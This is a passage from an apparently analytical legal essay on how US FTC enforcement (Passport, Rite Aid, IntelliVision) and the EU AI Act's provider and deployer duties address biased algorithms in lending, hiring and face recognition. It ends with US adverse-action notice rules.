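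In 2015 journalists at ProPublica found that the Princeton Review, a test-preparation company, charged between $6,600 and $8,400 for the same tutoring package, depending on the customer's zip code. Asian customers were almost twice as likely as others to get a higher price. ECOA and Title VII do not apply, because the company was neither lending nor hiring, but Section 5 could. A difference of up to $1,800 is a substantial injury, and a customer who saw only her own price had little chance to avoid it. The statute weighs that injury only against benefits to consumers or competition, so the company could not cite its extra profit and would have to point to something like lower prices for other families.

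Jillson took the last premise for granted, and most of the later dispute concerns it.

### The objections in Passport Automotive

The FTC first used the argument in an enforcement action in October 2022, against Passport Automotive Group, a chain of car dealerships, according to Mayer Brown's *US FTC Announces Landmark “Unfair” Discrimination Case Against Auto Dealer* (2022). That March, the FTC's four commissioners had split evenly over adding such a charge to a case against another dealer, Napleton. By October, a fifth commissioner had joined and a majority supported the charge.

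The alleged bias at Passport came from employees' discretion, not from an algorithm. Passport arranged loans for its customers and added a standard markup of two percentage points to the interest rate. Employees could reduce the markup for a customer who had a competing offer or a limit on monthly payments. Company policy required them to record the reason, but they did not follow the policy. The FTC alleged that between August 2017 and August 2020, Black customers paid on average $291 more in interest than similarly situated white customers, and Latino customers paid $235 more.

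The FTC charged Passport with credit discrimination under ECOA and, separately, with an unfair practice under Section 5. Kelley Drye's *Update on Discrimination and Unfairness* gives the vote as 4–1, with Christine Wilson dissenting in part. Noah Phillips, also a Republican, cast the vote against. His *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Noah Joshua Phillips* (2022) accepted the ECOA charge and opposed only the unfairness count.

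Phillips mainly disputed the assumption that Section 5 covers discrimination at all. He argued that when Congress forbids discrimination, it uses the word, names the protected groups and chooses the settings, such as housing or employment. It did none of this in Section 5. He also opposed using Section 5 to fill gaps between the discrimination statutes, because he thought Congress had left those gaps on purpose. ECOA, for instance, protects people on public assistance and Title VII does not, so an agency that extended the protection to hiring would be overruling Congress's choice.

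He also objected to how the FTC could weigh benefits. Under the Fair Housing Act, a defendant with a valid reason for a neutral policy wins unless the other side can point to a less discriminatory alternative. Section 5 has no such defence. The FTC could punish conduct that discrimination law permits by deciding that a policy's benefits were too small to justify its effects, even if the policy was legitimate and no less discriminatory alternative existed.

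Phillips also thought that his colleagues had misdescribed the injury. He argued that in Passport the majority treated the unequal effect of a company's practice as if it were the practice itself. The FTC's current commissioners make the same point in their August 2026 statement. They argue that a price gap by itself has no benefits to weigh against the harm, so a company accused in this way could hardly ever win. They do not dispute that consumers are unable to avoid the harm, but they object that this condition is too easy to satisfy, since customers seldom know of a disparity.

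Phillips's warning about where the theory might lead is less convincing. He suggested that the FTC could sue Spotify for recommending Ed Sheeran more often than Taylor Swift. But the statute requires a substantial injury to consumers, and it is hard to see how those recommendations would cause one.

### The Texas ruling and the replies

In September 2023 a federal judge in Texas accepted much of the same reasoning in a case against the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). The CFPB had changed its examination manual in 2022 to treat discrimination as unfair across consumer finance, even where no fair-lending law applied. The US Chamber of Commerce and several banking associations sued, and the judge set the change aside. The statute the manual was based on defines unfairness in almost the same words as the FTC Act.

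The judge held that such a large power needed clear wording. Congress had explicitly let the bureau enforce ECOA, which showed that it knew how to grant authority over discrimination, but the unfairness provision named no protected groups or defences. A district court's ruling does not bind other courts, and the case did not concern the FTC's own statute. Still, the two statutes are worded so similarly that the FTC would have had to persuade another judge to disagree with the ruling.

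The FTC never tested in court its theory that discrimination can be an unfair practice. It made that charge against a Wisconsin car dealer in 2023, the cash-advance app FloatMe in January 2024 and the Arizona dealer Coulter in August 2024, but no court ruled on it. One day after the Coulter settlement, the FTC filed a nearly identical case against Asbury Automotive, which intended to fight, and left the unfairness charge out. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner in the minority, concluded that the majority was deliberately keeping the theory from a judge. The timing makes that a reasonable inference.

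The majority gave its fullest defence in the Coulter case, where the FTC alleged that Latino customers had paid nearly $1,200 more in interest and add-on charges than similar white customers. In *Joint Statement of Chair Lina M. Khan, Commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter*, Khan, Slaughter and Bedoya (2024) asked their critics which part of the statutory test had failed: whether the customers had suffered no substantial injury, whether they could reasonably have avoided it, or whether charging them more somehow benefited consumers or competition. They also argued that Section 5 can cover conduct that breaks a discrimination law too, since prosecutors regularly charge one act under several statutes.

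Slaughter had defended the theory since 2021. She accepted that unfairness was an imperfect tool, because asking whether consumers could have avoided the injury and whether benefits outweighed it makes a discrimination case harder to prove. But she thought opaque algorithms made ordinary civil-rights claims harder to prove too, so enforcers should use the other protections consumers already had.

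These replies are strongest in cases where the unfairness charge adds little, such as a car-loan case, where ECOA already covers the conduct. The charge would add a great deal in a case like the tutoring prices, but there the critics can say that Congress chose not to legislate, and the majority's question about the three conditions does not rebut that objection.

A better reply is the analogy to data security. Phillips himself counted poor data security among the harms that Section 5 properly covers, although the 1938 Congress could not have imagined it. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), a hotel company argued that Congress had excluded data security from Section 5 by passing separate data-security laws for particular industries. A federal appeals court rejected the argument. Likewise, the existence of ECOA need not prevent the FTC from treating other discrimination as unfair. The analogy is imperfect,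 because a data-security case does not require the agency to decide which groups deserve protection. The Supreme Court has recently distrusted agencies that find broad new powers in old statutes, so the FTC would probably lose if it claimed that Section 5 forbids discrimination in general.

### Rite Aid

The FTC's strongest case about a biased algorithm, against the drugstore chain Rite Aid, did not need that claim. From October 2012 to July 2020, Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of its shops. The software compared customers with pictures of people the company suspected of earlier theft or other trouble, and alerted employees when it found a match. Employees then followed customers around the shop, searched them, told them to leave or called the police. Some employees accused customers, in front of their families, of shoplifting, Fortune (2023) reported.

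Thousands of the matches were wrong. According to the FTC, the system matched some customers to people whose pictures came from incidents thousands of miles away. In less than a week, it reported one person more than 900 times in over 130 shops across the country. Employees searched an 11-year-old girl after a false match. False matches were also more likely in shops in mainly Black and Asian communities than in mainly white ones. Customers had little chance to avoid any of this because Rite Aid told employees not to reveal the system to them or the press, according to Manatt's *FTC Bans Rite Aid From Using AI Facial Recognition*.

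The FTC's complaint concentrated on what Rite Aid had failed to do:

- It did not consider the risk of misidentifying people, including the higher risk for some because of race or sex.
- It did not test the system's accuracy before using it, or ask its suppliers whether they had.
- It let employees add poor-quality pictures, which made false matches more likely.
- It did not track how often the system was wrong once it was running.
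- It did not train employees properly or make clear to them that a match could be false.

These failures were the unfair practice. In its complaint, the FTC (2023) said they injured consumers in general, "and especially" Black, Asian, Latino and women consumers. A white man whom staff wrongly searched suffered the same kind of injury. Race mattered because it was a foreseeable source of error that the company ignored, but the FTC did not have to show that Section 5 protects racial groups.

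Framed this way, the case avoids Phillips's two best objections. It identifies a practice, using an unchecked system on the public, that is separate from the unequal results, and it needs no list of protected characteristics. When the present commissioners reviewed the agency's past charges of unfair discrimination in their 2026 statement, they did not include Rite Aid. A future FTC could therefore bring a similar case without contradicting them, as long as it charged careless use of the system, not discrimination.

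The theory could reach beyond shops to an online lender that adopted a scoring model without checking its errors, and so refused many good borrowers from a small group. That lender, too, would have harmed people by using an unchecked system. But the FTC would have a harder time proving injury, because a wrongful search is obvious to its victim, while a wrongly refused borrower may never find out that she would have repaid.

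No judge has ruled on the FTC's theory in the Rite Aid case either. Rite Aid settled, and WHYY's *Rite Aid banned from facial recognition tech use for 5 years* reports that the company disagreed with the allegations. The FTC voted 3–0, when it had only three commissioners, all Democrats.

The settlement barred Rite Aid from using face recognition for security for five years and required it to delete the pictures it had collected and any models or algorithms derived from them. If it later wanted to use a biometric system for security or surveillance, it first had to set up a monitoring programme. According to the law firm Baker Botts, the programme had to include written assessments, testing, training and documentation, and address unequal effects by race, ethnicity, sex, age or disability. Rite Aid had to test each system before use and at least once a year afterwards, in conditions close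 to those in its shops, and check whether error rates differed between groups. It had to stop using any system whose risks it could not control.

The settlement requires Rite Aid to do the testing that Jillson had recommended in 2021. Commissioner Alvaro Bedoya called it a baseline for what an algorithmic fairness programme should look like. It does not bind other firms, but they can read it as a sign of what the FTC then thought reasonable. Rite Aid closed its last shops in October 2025, before the ban expired.

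### Deceptive claims of fairness

The doubts about whether Section 5 covers discrimination do not apply to its ban on deception. A statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decision. The FTC also expects sellers to have a reasonable basis for factual claims about a product before making them. A company can therefore break the law by making a claim it never checked, even if nobody proves the claim false.

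Jillson's example is a developer who promises "100% unbiased hiring decisions" but built the algorithm with data that lacked racial or gender diversity. The deceived customer is the employer who buys the software, so a deception claim is especially useful against a provider, which may never make a decision about an applicant.

In December 2024, the FTC brought a case against IntelliVision Technologies, which sold face-recognition software for uses such as home security and advertised it as having "zero gender or racial bias". The company also claimed that the software had one of the highest accuracy rates on the market and had been trained on millions of faces. According to the FTC, the company had used pictures of only about 100,000 people and had created variants of them by computer. In tests by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US government's measurement laboratory,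 its algorithms were not among the 100 best, and their error rates varied between demographic groups.

The settlement, which became final in January 2025, bars IntelliVision from misrepresenting its software's accuracy or its performance across sexes, ethnicities and skin tones. The company must also support any future claim of accuracy or lack of bias with competent and reliable testing. In a post that month, FTC staff (2025) listed the case among the agency's actions against deceptive claims for AI products. All five commissioners had supported it, including the two Republicans who rejected discrimination claims under Section 5.

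Ferguson, one of the two, wrote separately about the word "bias". He pointed out that people use it in several senses, and he did not want the case to settle which was right. But because IntelliVision had not specified a sense, it needed evidence for every meaning that a reasonable customer might take from its claim.

This rule is demanding. Suppose a provider advertises a credit model as unbiased because it approves two groups at equal rates, but the model wrongly rejects a much larger share of creditworthy applicants in one group than in the other. A bank might reasonably have understood "unbiased" to mean equally accurate for both groups. The provider would be safer stating exactly what it measured.

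The weakness of this approach is that it penalizes deceptive claims about bias without requiring firms to reduce the bias. IntelliVision could keep selling the same software if it stopped calling it unbiased. A provider that never mentions fairness may escape liability altogether, because silence is usually deceptive only when it makes another statement misleading. People the software misidentifies gain nothing directly, because they were not the customers who relied on the advertisement.

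### What the FTC can order after AMG

The *AMG* ruling of April 2021, which cut the FTC's power to make companies pay, concerned payday-loan companies run by Scott Tucker. A lower court had ordered them to pay $1.27 billion for deceiving borrowers. The FTC had sued under section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it ask a court for a "permanent injunction", and courts had long let the agency use that section to recover consumers' money. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that practice because an injunction controls future conduct and does not pay people back for past harm.

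The FTC has other ways to obtain money, but each has conditions:

| Legal basis | What the FTC can obtain |
|---|---|
| Section 5, in an ordinary first case | An order to stop the practice, conditions on future conduct, deletion of data and models |
| Section 5, after the agency's own proceedings end in a final order | Refunds through a further lawsuit, if the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent |
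| Breach of an existing FTC order | Civil penalties of more than $50,000 for each violation |
| ECOA | Refunds, and civil penalties for knowing violations |
| Fair Credit Reporting Act | Civil penalties for a knowing pattern of violations |

A firm whose algorithm is biased by accident has rarely acted dishonestly, so under Section 5 alone it will seldom have to pay for a first violation. Neither Rite Aid nor IntelliVision paid consumers anything in its settlement. Having to delete a model can still be costly for a company that spent heavily to develop it, but the people harmed receive nothing.

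The car dealer Napleton paid $10 million, Passport paid more than $3.3 million and Coulter paid $2.6 million, according to Auto Remarketing's *FTC reviews 3 dealer group settlements after abandoning disparate impact*. All three cases included ECOA charges. Phillips had pointed out that the FTC could obtain neither refunds nor a civil penalty through the unfairness count against Passport. So the FTC depended on ECOA for compensation, and it now enforces that statute only against intentional discrimination.

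### Enforcement since January 2025

Under Chairman Ferguson, the FTC has retreated from the unfairness theory in both its cases and its policy. After dropping the discrimination charge against Asbury, the agency loosened the Napleton, Passport and Coulter settlements, and American Banker reports that it will no longer monitor or enforce their compliance duties. Consumer Finance Monitor considers the new view of Section 5 the more notable half of that month's policy statement, because it repudiated a position the agency had taken in Passport and Coulter.

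The agency has continued to bring deception cases about AI. In April 2025 it accused Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text, of advertising 98% accuracy when the tool was 53% accurate in tests on general writing. The company had trained the model on academic writing, so the tool did badly on everything else. Jillson had warned in 2021 about models built on data that did not represent the cases they would be used on, and Workado's model had that fault, though the case was not about race or sex. A company that sells an untested hiring model as fair still runs the same legal risk.

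## How the EU proposal divides the duty between provider and deployer

The European Commission's proposal gave separate duties to the provider, which makes a model, and the deployer, which uses it. The provider's list was much longer. In the loan case, the software company would have had to do most of the work on fairness before the bank scored any applicants. Section 5 of the FTC Act does not distinguish between a company that makes a biased model and one that uses it.

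### Product-safety law applied to AI

The Commission took this division from EU law on product safety. *Artificial intelligence act* (Madiega, 2021) traces the design to a framework the EU adopted in 2008 for goods such as toys and medical devices. A toy manufacturer has to check its product against EU requirements before selling it, keep documents showing that it complies, and attach the CE mark. National authorities can inspect toys on sale and order recalls. A parent who buys a toy has little to do beyond following the instructions.

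For high-risk AI, the EU proposal treats the provider, such as a software company, like a product's manufacturer and the deployer, such as a bank, like its buyer. The provider states the system's "intended purpose", such as estimating whether adults who apply for consumer loans in Germany will repay, and this largely determines what the provider has to check. For most systems the provider does the checking itself, so the CE mark on a credit-scoring model would represent the provider's own judgement that the model complies.

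Giving the provider most of the work makes sense because it has the training data and can change the model. When it corrects a fault, every bank that uses the model benefits. But the comparison with toys is imperfect, because a small part that can choke a child is dangerous in any home, while a model that treats one bank's applicants fairly may treat another bank's unfairly.

### What the provider had to do about bias

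Five articles of the 2021 proposal relate to bias. They require the provider to look for problems, reduce them and warn its customers about any that remain, but none limits how much a model's results may differ between groups.

Article 9 required a risk-management process that ran for as long as the system was in use. The provider had to identify the known and foreseeable risks, consider how customers might misuse the system, and take account of what it learned after the sale. It then had to remove each risk through design as far as possible. A credit model, for example, might underrate people with short credit histories, who include many recent immigrants. The provider might add records of rent payments to the data, or warn banks not to rely on the score alone for these applicants. Any remaining risk had to be "judged acceptable". The article did not specify who would judge this, so the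 provider decided unless an authority later disagreed.

Article 10 dealt with the data used to train and test the system. The provider had to manage how it collected and labelled the data, look for gaps, and carry out an "examination in view of possible biases". It also had to state its assumptions about what the data measured. This last requirement addresses the fault in the health-care algorithm that the FTC staff cited, which used the cost of treatment as a measure of need, because a developer who has to write down such an assumption is more likely to notice what is wrong with it.

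The data had to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". They also had to have suitable statistical properties for the groups on whom customers would use the system, and reflect the place and setting of its use. A provider could not, for example, simply train a model on salaried borrowers in Munich and sell it for use among farmers in rural Portugal.

No lender's data could meet this standard if it were read literally, because the outcomes for refused applicants are always missing. The article was also too vague about bias. It required the provider to examine the data for bias but did not define the term or specify what to do about any bias the provider found. A duty to act had to come from the general article on risk.

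Article 13 required the provider to give customers instructions that stated the system's accuracy, the circumstances that could reduce it, and the system's performance "as regards the persons or groups of persons" on whom customers would use it. This information could have alerted a bank to a problem, for example that the model wrongly rejected 5% of creditworthy applicants in one group and 20% in another. But the article did not specify the groups or the measure, so a provider could report results by age and leave out ethnicity.

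Article 14, on human oversight, required the provider to design the system so that people at the bank could understand its limits, avoid trusting it too much, and override or stop it. The provider could build these safeguards into the software or describe measures for the bank to take. For example, a credit model might alert the loan officer when an applicant's file contains too little information for a reliable score.

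The rule was stricter for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, requiring two people to confirm a match before anyone acted on it. In Rite Aid's shops, a single false alert could lead employees to search a customer.

This kind of oversight does little about bias in lending. A loan officer who reviews one file at a time may notice an odd refusal but cannot see that the model refuses one group too often. Someone has to compare thousands of decisions to detect that, and Article 14 did not require the bank to do so.

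Article 15 required providers of systems that go on learning after the sale to take measures against feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs become the data it learns from. Suppose a bank's model wrongly rates one district as risky. The bank lends to few people there, so its new records contain few good borrowers from the district, and further training does little to correct the error. A provider could have the bank approve a small random sample of the applicants the model would refuse, and see how many repay. The article did not cover models that stay fixed in use. If the provider trained a new version each year on the bank's records, the same loop could develop, but only the rules on data and risk would apply.

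### The deployer's shorter list

The deployer had six duties under Article 29:

- Use the system according to the provider's instructions.
- Make sure that the input data are relevant to the system's purpose, as far as the deployer controls them.
- Monitor how the system works, again on the basis of the instructions.
- Stop using it and tell the provider or distributor if it may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or if a serious incident or malfunction occurs.
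- Keep the logs that the system generates.
- Use the provider's information when data-protection law requires an assessment of the risks to people's privacy and other rights.

Input data are the facts about an applicant that the bank enters to get a score. A bank would break the second rule if it entered income figures from five years ago. It might not break the rule by using the model on a kind of applicant missing from the training data, because each applicant's details could still be relevant.

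The list was even shorter for banks. The proposal treated a bank as meeting its monitoring duty if it followed existing banking rules on internal governance. Those rules are meant to keep banks soundly managed, and a bank can follow them without comparing its approval rates for different ethnic groups.

Under Article 28, a deployer took on the provider's duties if it put a high-risk system on the market or into service under its own name, changed the system's intended purpose, or substantially modified it. In the last two cases, the original provider no longer counted as a provider. A bank that built its own scoring model had the duties of both provider and deployer from the start.

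The proposed fines reflected the emphasis on the provider. A provider whose system failed Article 10's data requirements could be fined up to €30 million or 6% of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher. The only other breach with that maximum was the use of banned practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring. For most other breaches, including those by deployers, the limit was €20 million or 4%, and for misleading the authorities it was €10 million or 2%. A company with a turnover of €1 billion could therefore have been fined up to €60 million for poor data governance, but no more than €40 million for ignoring the instructions.

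### The choices that remain with the deployer

Critics objected that this put too little responsibility on the deployer. A bank, for example, decides which applicants to score, how to use the result and where to set the cut-off, and each decision can change whom the model disadvantages.

The same model can produce different disparities between groups depending on the cut-off the deployer chooses. Suppose two banks buy the same software, with the same training data and instructions. The first approves applicants whose estimated chance of default is below 10%, which admits 80% of group A and 72% of group B. The selection-rate ratio is 72/80 = 0.90. The second bank sets the cut-off at 4%, which admits 50% of group A and 30% of group B. Its ratio is 30/50 = 0.60, far below the four-fifths that US agencies have used as a warning sign. The provider can test several cut-offs in advance, but each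 bank decides which one to use.

Lilian Edwards, a scholar of internet law, argued in a 2022 opinion for the Ada Lovelace Institute that AI differs from a manufactured product because many parties handle it and it affects people differently in each setting. Bulgaria, a member state, also had questions. Its comments in the Council of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) address the data requirements and, in part, how responsibilities are divided between the parties.

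Many deployers are small employers with no statisticians, and they could do little to meet a duty to analyse a model. This is a reasonable defence of the Commission's approach, but it is a better argument for exempting small firms than for asking so little of a bank. A bank employs people to measure risk and, unlike the provider, knows who applied, whom it approved and which borrowers repaid.

The second criticism was that the proposal overlooked the people affected by AI decisions. It gave a refused applicant no right to learn that a high-risk system had scored her, to have the decision explained or to complain to the authority in charge. In a joint opinion of June 2021, the EU's data-protection authorities called the absence of affected individuals from the text a blind spot. Madiega lists stronger enforcement and redress among the changes that experts and other interested parties wanted.

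Under other laws, the applicant could still complain to a data-protection authority about the bank's use of her data or sue for discrimination. But after the *Meister* ruling, a claimant who suspects discrimination has no right under the equality directives to demand the other side's information. The proposal required detailed records about the model but gave her no way to benefit from them, so it left her problem largely unsolved.

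In 2020, Parliament had asked for strict liability for operators of high-risk systems, which would have made them pay for certain harm even if they had not been careless. The Commission proposed a weaker AI liability directive in 2022 and abandoned it in 2025.

### What the 2024 Act changed for providers

Parliament and the Council kept the product-safety design but rewrote several of the provider's duties. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, gives the current wording of most of the affected articles.

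The best-known change softened the standard for data. The data must now be relevant and "sufficiently representative", and the provider must make them as accurate and complete as it can for the system's purpose. Providers can meet this standard, unlike the old one. For example, a provider may use a lender's records that lack outcomes for refused applicants, as long as it has done what it can about the gap. But the rule is less certain, because a provider and an authority may disagree about how much effort is enough.

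Article 10 became stricter about bias. Providers must now examine their data for biases that are likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs. The rule therefore covers the feedback loop in a model that the provider retrains every year. A new point also requires "appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate" the biases found, whereas under the 2021 wording a provider could have argued that it only had to look for them.

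Two less noticed changes favour providers. The instructions now have to report performance for specific groups only "when appropriate", a condition that was not in the 2021 text. This gives a provider some room to argue that an unflattering comparison can be left out. Article 9 now covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. If a bank ignores a warning and scores people for whom the model is unsuitable, the provider may still have complied with the article.

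### New duties for deployers

Article 26 replaced the proposal's Article 29 and is considerably longer. A deployer must now assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. The 2021 proposal required the provider to make oversight possible but did not expressly require the bank to put a capable person in charge of it.

Input data must be "sufficiently representative" as well as relevant. This requirement makes more sense for applicants as a group than for one applicant's file, which cannot represent anybody else. A bank would then have to ask whether its applicants resemble the people for whom the provider designed the model. On that reading, the Act regulates the deployer's choice of population, though no court has yet said so.

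The rules on reporting also became stricter. A bank that has reason to think the system presents a risk must suspend it and inform both the provider and the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. A serious incident now includes an infringement of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so a bank that discovers its model has caused unlawful discrimination must report it immediately. The exception for banks remains, but it concerns monitoring and does not appear to remove the duty to report. Banks therefore have an incentive not to compare their results by group, because they are then less likely to find anything to report.

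Deployers must also tell people when they use a listed high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them. Employers must inform affected workers and their representatives before introducing one at work. Every deployer must keep the logs it controls for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise.

### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 is the Act's most direct answer to the claim that deployers had too few duties under the proposal. Before first using a high-risk system, certain deployers must assess how it may affect people's fundamental rights. The assessment must describe how and how often the deployer will use the system, which groups it is likely to affect, how it may harm them, and who will oversee it. It must also explain what the deployer will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain. The deployer must then notify the authority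 of the results.

The duty applies to public bodies and to private companies that provide public services, except for systems that run critical infrastructure. It also applies to any deployer that uses AI to evaluate people's creditworthiness, or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. The bank in the loan case would have to make an assessment, but a private manufacturer that uses a classifier to reject job applicants would not, even though the Act also treats hiring systems as high-risk.

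The article requires a description but does not expressly require measurement. A bank could write that members of ethnic minorities may be at greater risk of wrongful refusal, name the manager who handles complaints, and start using the model without comparing any approval rates. In similar cases, it may rely on an earlier assessment or on one the provider made. The assessment's value depends on what the authority does with the results, and the article does not require the authority to approve them before the bank starts using the model.

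### Rights to an explanation and to complain

Article 86 gives the refused applicant the right to ask the bank for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies if the decision rests on the output of a listed high-risk system, has legal or similarly significant effects on her, and in her view harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. A refused loan will often qualify. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. Data-protection law covers some fully automated decisions, so Article 86 adds most where a person at the bank made the final decision with the help of a score.

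An explanation of one decision may not reveal discrimination. The bank might tell the applicant that the model gave most weight to her short time at her present address. She could correct a mistake in her file, but she would not learn that the model underrates her whole ethnic group. To find that out, she would need figures about other applicants, which Article 86 does not entitle her to.

Article 85 lets anyone with grounds to think someone has broken the Act complain to the market surveillance authority. The authority must take complaints into account in its work, but the article does not entitle a complainant to a decision on her case or to compensation.

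### When a deployer becomes a provider

Article 25 of the Act keeps the rule that a deployer can take on the provider's duties, and extends it to changes of purpose that make a system high-risk. The 2021 rule on changes of purpose covered only systems that were already high-risk. Suppose a bank buys software that predicts which customers will respond to advertising, which is not a high-risk use, and then uses it to score loan applicants. The Act clearly makes the bank the provider of a high-risk system.

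The rule on substantial modification is harder to apply. It covers a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's purpose. If the instructions let each bank choose its own cut-off, a bank that changes the cut-off should remain a deployer. If a bank retrains the model on its own customers' data and the provider did not plan for this, the bank may well become the provider.

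This can discourage a bank from correcting bias itself. A bank that adjusts the scores because its model underrates one group may take on all of the provider's duties. Reporting the fault and waiting for the provider to fix it would be legally safer, although suspending the model in the meantime could be expensive.

### Lower fines for poor data governance

The final Act raised the maximum fine for banned practices but took data governance out of the top tier.

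| Breach | 2021 proposal | Current text |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | €30 million or 6% | €35 million or 7% |
| Provider's data governance | €30 million or 6% | €15 million or 3% |
| Provider's other main duties | €20 million or 4% | €15 million or 3% |
| Deployer's duties (Article 29, now 26) | €20 million or 4% | €15 million or 3% |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment | No such duty | Penalties set by each member state |
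| Misleading the authorities | €10 million or 2% | €7.5 million or 1% |

The percentages refer to worldwide annual turnover. The limit is normally the higher of the two amounts, but the Act uses the lower for small and medium-sized firms. A provider with a turnover of €1 billion now risks a fine of at most €30 million for poor data governance, half the maximum the Commission proposed.

The Act's list of breaches that carry a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover leaves out Article 27, which requires the impact assessment. Each member state must decide how to penalise a bank that skips it, so enforcement of the deployer's most important new duty may be among the most uneven.

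### What the 2026 omnibus altered

The Digital Omnibus postponed these duties and changed several provisions around them, but it did not change the wording of Articles 9, 13, 14, 15, 26 or 86.

In the omnibus's recitals, the European Union acknowledged that deployers' actions could also cause harmful bias, which is close to what critics had said in 2021. In response, a new Article 4a allows deployers, in exceptional cases, to use sensitive data such as ethnic origin to detect and correct bias, as providers already could. The text that the Council of the EU published adds that this "does not create any obligation" to do so. A bank therefore has a clearer legal basis for testing its model for ethnic bias but can choose not to test.

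The impact assessment remains, although, according to ECNL's *AI Omnibus*, some in industry wanted to abolish it. ECNL, a civil-society group, welcomed the outcome. A deployer may now refer to its data-protection assessment or copy in the relevant parts instead of writing the same material twice, but it must still cover any effects on fundamental rights that the other document omits. The AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, must supply a questionnaire for this purpose.

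Lawmakers also strengthened Article 25. If a bank becomes the provider of a system, the original provider's duty to help now expressly includes handing over adequate technical documentation, disclosing the system's known limitations and the ways it fails, and giving the bank access for testing. None of this applies if the original provider clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. Breaking these rules now carries a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover.

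Bodies that enforce equality law can obtain the documents that the Act requires, but under the omnibus their requests go through the market surveillance authority, which must ask the provider or deployer for the documents where necessary. The bodies keep any power they have under other laws to ask a company directly. Going to such a body may be the refused applicant's most practical route, since it could obtain test results that she has no right to see herself.

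The rules on staff knowledge became weaker. From February 2025, providers and deployers had to take measures to ensure, as best they could, that their staff understood AI well enough. They now have to take measures to help their staff develop that understanding, but need not guarantee any particular level. The separate rule in Article 26 that competent people must oversee a high-risk system did not change.

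The provision on older systems may be the most consequential. The Act's high-risk rules do not apply to a system that was on the market or in use before they take effect, unless its design later changes significantly. The omnibus moved that cut-off to December 2027 for credit scoring, and a recital extends the exemption to every copy of the same type and model. A provider that sells one copy of a scoring model in November 2027 could keep selling the unchanged model to other banks for years without meeting the new requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless, but private banks have no such deadline.

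### One credit model from developer to refusal

For a new model that the software company first sells after December 2027, the table compares what the 2021 proposal would have required with what the amended Act will require.

| Step | 2021 proposal | Current text |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the data | Provider examines them for bias and makes them error-free and complete | Provider examines them, acts on any bias and removes errors and gaps as far as possible |
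| Writing the instructions | Provider reports performance for the groups concerned | Provider does this "when appropriate" |
| Preparing to use the model | Bank makes any data-protection assessment that the law requires | Bank also assesses the effect on fundamental rights and appoints competent overseers |
| Choosing the cut-off | Bank follows the instructions | Bank follows the instructions |
| Scoring an applicant | Bank enters relevant data | Bank enters relevant and sufficiently representative data, and tells her about the system |
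| Refusing her | Bank need not explain | Bank explains the decision if she asks |
| Discovering bias | Bank suspends the model and tells the provider | Bank also tells the authority |
| Correcting the model | Provider corrects, withdraws or recalls it | Provider corrects, withdraws, disables or recalls it |

In the loan case, people from the applicant's ethnic group repay more often than the model predicts. The software company can first discover this when it examines its data, but only if it can tell which past borrowers belonged to the group. The bank can next discover it when it assesses the effect on fundamental rights. The bank has no results of its own yet, so it may depend on whatever the software company included in its instructions.

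The best evidence appears once some of the bank's borrowers have repaid and others have defaulted. The bank could then compare predicted and actual repayment for each group, if it had data on which group each borrower belongs to. Article 26 requires the bank to monitor the model on the basis of the software company's instructions, so the comparison may depend on whether the company asked for it. Even if it did, the bank can satisfy the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules that already apply to it.

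## What the duties mean for a lender, an employer and a court

A bank, an employer and a judge can all use the same kind of classifier, which predicts a person's behavior from records of similar people. But the law gives them different duties, and a refused borrower can learn much more about her score than a rejected job applicant can about his.

In the EU, all three uses appear in Annex III, the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, as they did in the European Commission's 2021 proposal. The list classifies systems by their intended purpose, and under the proposal every system with a listed purpose counted as high-risk. The final Act exempts a system that does only a minor task, such as converting CVs into a common format. This exception does not cover profiling, which means automatically evaluating people from their personal data, so a system that scores borrowers, job applicants or offenders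 remains high-risk. In May 2026 the Commission consulted on its reading of the list in the *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

### Which lenders the AI Act covers

The credit entry covers systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores. The Commission explained in 2021 that these scores can determine access to housing, electricity and telephone services as well as loans. Its draft exempted small providers that built a system for their own use, so a small online lender that built its own model would have had no high-risk duties. The final Act dropped that exemption and added one for systems that detect financial fraud, so the credit entry does not protect an applicant whom a bank turns away because a fraud detector flagged her.

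The Act also bans some kinds of social scoring. The ban proposed in 2021 covered only public authorities, but the final one also covers companies. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, ordinary credit scoring based on relevant financial data is not prohibited. A lender that lowered people's scores for unrelated social behaviour could break the ban.

### Reasons for a refusal in the United States

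The 2021 EU proposal gave a refused applicant no right to an explanation, but American lenders had owed applicants one for decades. Under Regulation B, a lender must tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving her completed application. If it refuses her, it must send an adverse-action notice that states its specific reasons or tells her that she can ask for them. The lender must give the main reasons it actually relied on, not just say that she failed to reach the qualifying score. The official commentary suggests listing no more than four reasons.

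The commentary also describes a way to find the reasons in a scoring system. The lender compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average among applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark, and reports the largest shortfalls. Suppose the figures are these:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average near the pass mark | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 48 | 50 | 2 |
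| Income | 30 | 34 | 4 |
| Existing debts | 12 | 22 | 10 |
| Time at present address | 3 | 18 | 15 |

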